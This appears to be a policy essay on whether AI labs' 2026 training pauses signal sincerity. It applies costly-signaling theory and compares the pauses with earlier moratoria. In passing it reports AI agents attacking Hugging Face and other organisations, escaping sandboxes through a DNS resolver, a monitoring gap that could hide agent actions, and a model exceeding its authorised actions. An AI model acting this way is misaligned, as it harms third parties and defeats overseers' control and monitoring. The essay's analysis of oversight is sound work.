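A ban on the largest new training runs might be roughly verifiable within a few years. Inspectors could combine existing methods and look for groups of 100,000 chips or more, but they would need access that no government has yet agreed to give. Verifying an exact limit on the computing used in each run would have to wait for better sensors and secure ways to repeat parts of the training. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for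 verification.

Rules on how labs use their models internally are much further from being verifiable. Under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a lab could use its new model for safety work but not to build a more capable one. Both uses might involve the same staff, chips and code, so inspectors could not distinguish them by metering power. Evaluators embedded in the lab might be able to, but a rival government would have to trust people inside a foreign company.

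No technical method yet proposed could detect small training runs, secret research on better methods or copies of open-weight models. An agreement restricting them would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

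## What a pause in frontier training signals

OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had paused some training in 2026, but no inspector observed the pauses. Outsiders had to judge how much this revealed about whether the companies would accept binding limits. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem between governments, in which a government that plans to break its word will make the same promises as one that plans to keep it.

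### Costly signals

Suppose there are two kinds of lab. A sincere lab would hold back for safety and would welcome a law requiring every lab to do the same. A bluffing lab wants to be seen as cautious without holding back. Both gain if outsiders believe they are sincere, but the sincere lab gains more because that belief might lead to the law or cooperation it wants, while the bluffing lab gets only good press.

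Let the gain be 5 for the sincere lab and 2 for the bluffing one (both numbers are invented). A pause that costs 1 is worthwhile for both, so it reveals nothing. A pause that costs 3 is worthwhile only for the sincere lab, and outsiders who see it can tell which kind of lab they are dealing with. At a cost of 6, neither lab pauses. A pause therefore separates the two when

bluffing lab's gain < cost of the pause < sincere lab's gain

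Outsiders rarely know these numbers, so in practice a pause only shifts their estimate. Let p be the probability of sincerity they started with, and b the chance that a bluffing lab would pause in the same circumstances. If a sincere lab would certainly pause, then

P(sincere, given a pause) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

Someone who is 50% confident that a lab is sincere stays at 50% after it pauses if every bluffing lab would also pause. The estimate rises to 67% if half of them would, and to 91% if one in ten would. Much of the argument about the pauses of 2026 is about b, the probability that a company that didn't care about safety would also have paused.

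*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish it only if it backs down.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in two respects at once, when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. That leaves room for two more kinds, which he called installment costs and reducible costs. The examples in this table apply his scheme to AI labs:

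| | Cost falls whatever the lab does later | Cost depends on whether the lab keeps its word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Paid now** | Sunk: weeks of lost training | Reducible: a deposit that the lab gets back if it complies |
| **Paid later** | Installment: extra monitoring in every future run | Tied hands: lawsuits or lost trust after a broken promise |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four kinds to AI. It treats public commitments to test models as tied hands, and long-term checks on the use of chips as installments. One of its case studies, on companies that release language models, describes how Anthropic held back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. The brief interprets this as a costly signal that the company did not want to encourage a rush.

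Quek ran experiments in which people judged how credible various signals were. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, low costs made a signal no more convincing than no cost at all, and only high costs made a clear difference. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. Quek studied disputes between states, so applying the results to companies involves some guesswork, but a delay of a few days might earn a lab no more trust than a press release.

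A signal can also be expensive and still easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for acts that a company would find hard or impossible to do without good intentions. Publishing ethical principles fails this test badly. A pause does better but is still fairly easy to fake, because labs do not pretrain models continuously. A lab that was waiting for chips or data anyway could describe the gap in training as a safety measure.

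### Questions to ask about a pause

This theory suggests five questions about a lab's sincerity:

1. **What exactly stopped?** A lab loses little by stopping something it can easily replace with other work.
2. **What did it cost, beyond repairs the lab had to make anyway?**
3. **Could outsiders check that the activity stopped?**
4. **Did the lab publish a restart condition in advance, and who decides whether it has met the condition?** Without one, the lab can restart whenever it likes without breaking its word.
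5. **Did the lab have another reason to do it?** The gain that matters is the one its leaders expected when they decided.

Whether rivals or governments changed course after a pause also matters, but it shows the pause's effect more than the lab's sincerity, since even a sincere lab may stop training and find that nobody follows.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and adds that its largest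 planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two-week pause to late July. People usually place it in August because OpenAI announced it on the 18th. By then the pause was over, so nobody outside OpenAI could check it while it lasted or hold the company to a restart condition.

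OpenAI says the new security measures came at "great cost" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of the pause. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This is an installment cost, and in one way a better signal than the two-week pause, because OpenAI has to keep paying it after public attention fades. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's systems to verify that it is still paying.

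OpenAI later wrote that the pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough. It also said that some research had continued. But a bluffing lab would very probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, the victim had gone to the police, and a second break-in would have hurt OpenAI more than losing two weeks. With b close to 1, the pause shows that OpenAI can stop part of its training, but it is very weak evidence about whether OpenAI would stop if it had less to fear.

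The September pause was broader. On the 20th, an agent doing a search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads a safety team there, wrote that "all inference" for those models remained stopped. He presumably meant use inside the company, since OpenAI's later statement refers to "internal inference".

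This time OpenAI published its restart condition while the pause was under way. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It had teams of agents try to escape. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them break out of isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

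After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It didn't announce this until 23 October, so for 22 days people who relied on its public statements couldn't know that the pause was over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses during an earlier pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

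OpenAI therefore set the condition for restarting and decided on its own that it had met it. The condition was still useful, because the search for weaknesses found real ones and OpenAI did not restart until it had dealt with them. Kahn also points out that the two-week pause was not enough to prevent further unauthorised internet access. The September escape was the first such access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new protections, and it came only 33 days after the announcement, though the agent did far less harm than those in July.

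### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI gave up sales by doing this while competitors had new models to offer. The news came out through a newspaper, so publicity was probably not the main motive. But customers give agents access to their files and accounts, and a vendor that sells an agent known to overstep its instructions risks complaints and lawsuits. An ordinary software company might hold back a product for the same reason.

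The decision also applied to only one version. By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had published test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had continued developing the series.

### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

Over the summer, after discovering that Claude had broken into three organisations, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier, according to its post of 31 August. Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally work on pretraining moved to security and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers also moved, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return.

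The engineers began moving off products in April, according to Fortune (2026), about three months before Anthropic found the intrusions, so the scandal can't explain all of the reassignments. Reassigning staff is also harder to fake than idling a cluster, at least in front of the company's own employees. But Anthropic set the criteria for the engineers' return and decided when those criteria had been met.

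Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a reasonable suspicion of one prompted the decision. If that is true, this delay differs from the other training pauses, which incidents best explain. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, delayed full internal use of one, and introduced the 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help make its successors more capable.

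Much of Anthropic's other work continued. The company had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and in November it gave Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Staff moved to safety, security and alignment work, which presumably still used some of the company's computing power.

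Amodei speaks of "costly delays". If Anthropic spent its reported $518 billion of computing commitments evenly over the decade, it would spend about $1 billion a week, so leaving every machine idle for six weeks would cost about $6 billion. The true cost is probably much lower, because most of the machines had other work and the company is likely to spend more in later years. Losing six weeks of a lead that Amodei measures in months may matter more than the money.

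The pause also benefited Anthropic, as any company with valuable secrets would want to fix vulnerabilities in its systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 of them in its internal systems.

Anthropic will start pretraining in January, or extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. This is a weak commitment because Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied. Breaking an earlier expectation also didn't deter investors. In February Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and in November investors still bought a record amount of its shares.

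| | OpenAI, from late July | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, November to January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, some internal use | Riskier training environments, external cyber tests, new product features | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | October public release | Pretraining of the next model, general release of new frontier models |
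| What continued | Other research, customer products | Other training, existing products | Work on less capable models | Development of a successor | Releases to vetted customers, safety work |
| Known cost | Two weeks, then about 20% more computing for monitored models | About 150 engineers moved | 11 days | Lost or delayed sales | At least six weeks |
| Outside check | None known, announced afterwards | None known | METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes | None known | METR has staff inside |
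| Restart condition | None published beforehand | Criteria for returning staff, set by Anthropic | Published during the pause, judged by OpenAI | None known | Anthropic's own satisfaction |
| Other likely motive | Avoiding another break-in | Avoiding another break-in | Avoiding another escape | Avoiding complaints and lawsuits | Better security, reputation |
| Matching step by a rival | Anthropic paused after its own intrusions | OpenAI had already paused | None known | None known | None known by early December |

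The labs have become quicker to announce their pauses. OpenAI disclosed its first pause after it had ended and its second after five days. Anthropic announced the winter delay with at least a month still to run. Early disclosure makes a pause easier to check and more embarrassing for a lab to cut short.

### How others judged the pauses

Investors seemed to like the winter delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, WPXI reports. Scripps News put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion around that time, so the rise was worth roughly $180 billion to $205 billion, depending on whether that value predates the jump. That gain is at least thirty times the crude estimate for six weeks of computing costs.

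If the delay caused the rise, a bluffing lab would gladly have announced one too. But the cause is uncertain. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to UNN, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Tech Trenches noted that the prospectus already mentioned the delay, so attentive investors would have known about it before the shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei could also hardly have counted on the price rising. Still, the rise shows that a six-week delay need not frighten shareholders, which weakens the argument that a listed lab cannot afford to stop.

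OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, as Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the pause ended, according to 9to5Google. The launches show that one lab's pause did not persuade either company to hold back finished models. They are not evidence that the companies sped up to take advantage, since both had presumably trained the models well before. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Altman and Brockman published their ideas about limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, and neither of their two principles was to delay OpenAI's own training.

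On 26 September, the day after OpenAI disclosed its second pause, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The accord he signed with the companies three days later does not require labs to stop anything.

Many safety experts welcomed the summer pauses, but some wanted more, according to Fortune. Häggström mocked the 14-day winter delay, and UNN attributed its length to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

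That difference need not be hypocrisy, because a sincere lab might well accept a longer wait by law, which would delay its rivals too, than it would choose voluntarily. But a bluffing lab would also choose a short voluntary wait. The 14 days therefore don't help much to tell a sincere lab from a bluffing one, although Amodei presents his company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles.

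Some critics see marketing, and others see an attempt to shape rules to suit big labs. Axios observed that both companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and that neither was stopping. thezvi finds Anthropic's record mixed. He accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not, and that it is still racing towards superintelligence.

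The accusation of regulatory capture is harder to test with a pause, because a lab that already follows the rule it proposes would gain if the law imposed that rule on less prepared competitors, whether or not the lab is sincere. Legislators would do better to examine whether the rule reduces risk and whether a smaller company could comply with it than to guess at the proposer's motives.

### Does a pause show that self-regulation works?

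People who favour self-regulation can point out that the labs acted faster than any government. OpenAI stopped much of its most advanced work within days of an escape, at a time when no American regulator had clear power to order a halt. Its staff knew which systems to shut down, and their search for weaknesses uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. An official who first had to gather evidence and give notice might have taken longer and made a worse decision.

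People who favour a law can cite the same events. Both of OpenAI's training pauses began after its agents had got out. OpenAI alone decided when to restart, and its first repairs left a gap. Other labs were free to continue. Above all, the public can see only the pauses that happened. A list of voluntary pauses would not show, for example, that in June OpenAI staff let a run continue after an alert that should probably have stopped it.

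The first argument is about how quickly a lab can stop, and the second is mostly about who decides that it should stop and when it may restart. The evidence of 2026 supports letting labs stop immediately on their own initiative. It gives little support to leaving the restart entirely to them, because that is when a lab has most to gain from deciding it has done enough. A law could easily let labs stop on their own but require approval to restart, just as an airline can ground its own aircraft but needs the regulator's approval to return a faulty model to service.

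The pauses also weaken one argument against such a law, Amodei's claim that a general pause is infeasible. OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic for at least six weeks without an obvious commercial disaster, so short interruptions are clearly feasible. But the pauses provide little evidence on whether labs could stop for years, which would also require the checks on hidden chips that a global pause depends on.

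### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before, with very different results.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, shortly after they began talks on a ban, though no treaty required them to stop. The talks stalled over inspection, chiefly because seismographs could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

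On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, after preparing in secret. It conducted more than 50 tests that autumn, including the most powerful man-made explosion ever, and the United States resumed its own testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides and negotiators had left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree how to verify them.

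The Soviet government could observe the nuclear test moratorium while preparing to end it, so nearly three years of restraint revealed little about what it would do next. Similarly, a lab that delays pretraining can still collect data, install chips and improve its methods, which may make the next run faster. The pause on tests may have helped to keep the talks going, but the eventual treaty depended on choosing a rule that each side could check.

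The moratorium on recombinant DNA was shorter and went better. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider issuing guidelines for such work and called for an international meeting.

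That meeting took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 people, most of them scientists, replaced the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the expected danger rose. The NIH turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, so most of the scientists concerned had strong reason to follow them. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. Congress debated several bills to cover everyone and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The episode is therefore also a precedent for people who hope a voluntary pause will make legislation unnecessary.

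In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily, and later let some of the projects continue. The government said at the start that the pause would last until it had assessed the risks and adopted a policy, which took just over three years. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a system in which a government panel reviewed the riskiest proposals. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and the system didn't cover privately funded work.

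Two of the three pauses, the biological ones, led fairly directly to rules. In each case someone had planned what should replace the pause, and a government agency could enforce the new rules because it funded the research. The nuclear powers held talks, but no authority above them had similar leverage, so they had to wait for a rule that suited them all.

Frontier labs resemble the nuclear powers more than the biologists in this respect. Investors and customers pay for their research, so a government can't control it by attaching conditions to grants. It would have to require a licence, or control something else the labs depend on, such as chips. The biologists also had much less money at stake in 1974, when there was hardly any biotechnology industry, and could wait seven months without losing a market.

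### What would make a pause a step towards a binding rule

A lab that wanted its pause to lead to a law could borrow from the Berg letter. It would say which activity it was stopping and from what date, ask a named agency to draft a rule, and promise to wait at least until an agreed meeting had discussed the draft. It could also back a bill with the same terms. None of the 2026 pauses had an end tied to rulemaking in this way. Amodei's essay comes closest, since he proposes legislation alongside the delay, but pretraining can start in January whether or not Congress has acted.

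The condition for restarting training should be specific enough that the lab could fail it, and someone outside the lab should judge whether it has been met. For a security pause like OpenAI's, the condition might be that independent testers spend a set number of days trying to escape from the repaired system without success. The testers would publish the result before training resumed. METR and Redwood had already found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, so outside testers have the skills, but they would need access at short notice.

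A conditional promise would reveal more about whether a lab wants the law than a short unilateral wait would. Anthropic, for example, could promise to wait 60 days after each major model if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. A lab that really wanted the law would lose little by offering this, because it would have to wait the full 60 days only if its main rivals did too. A lab that was bluffing would risk having its rivals accept. Competition law could prevent such an agreement, but a government that wanted to help could permit it.

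Each lab could also put down a deposit, which it would lose if it restarted training too early and get back if it kept its word. Quek's experiments suggest that costs of this kind can build trust even when they are fairly low, but the deposit would still have to be large enough to matter to companies of this size. An outside trustee would have to hold the money and decide on any breach. The deposit would act as a small private fine, and legislators could see how well penalties work before writing them into law.

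Anthropic's decision in January is an early chance to try some of this. The company could publish the safety results it has been waiting for and let METR judge whether they meet a standard set in advance. Legislators would then have a working example of the capability thresholds that Amodei wants in law. If Anthropic only announces that it is satisfied and starts training, legislators will have learned mainly that the company was able to wait six weeks.
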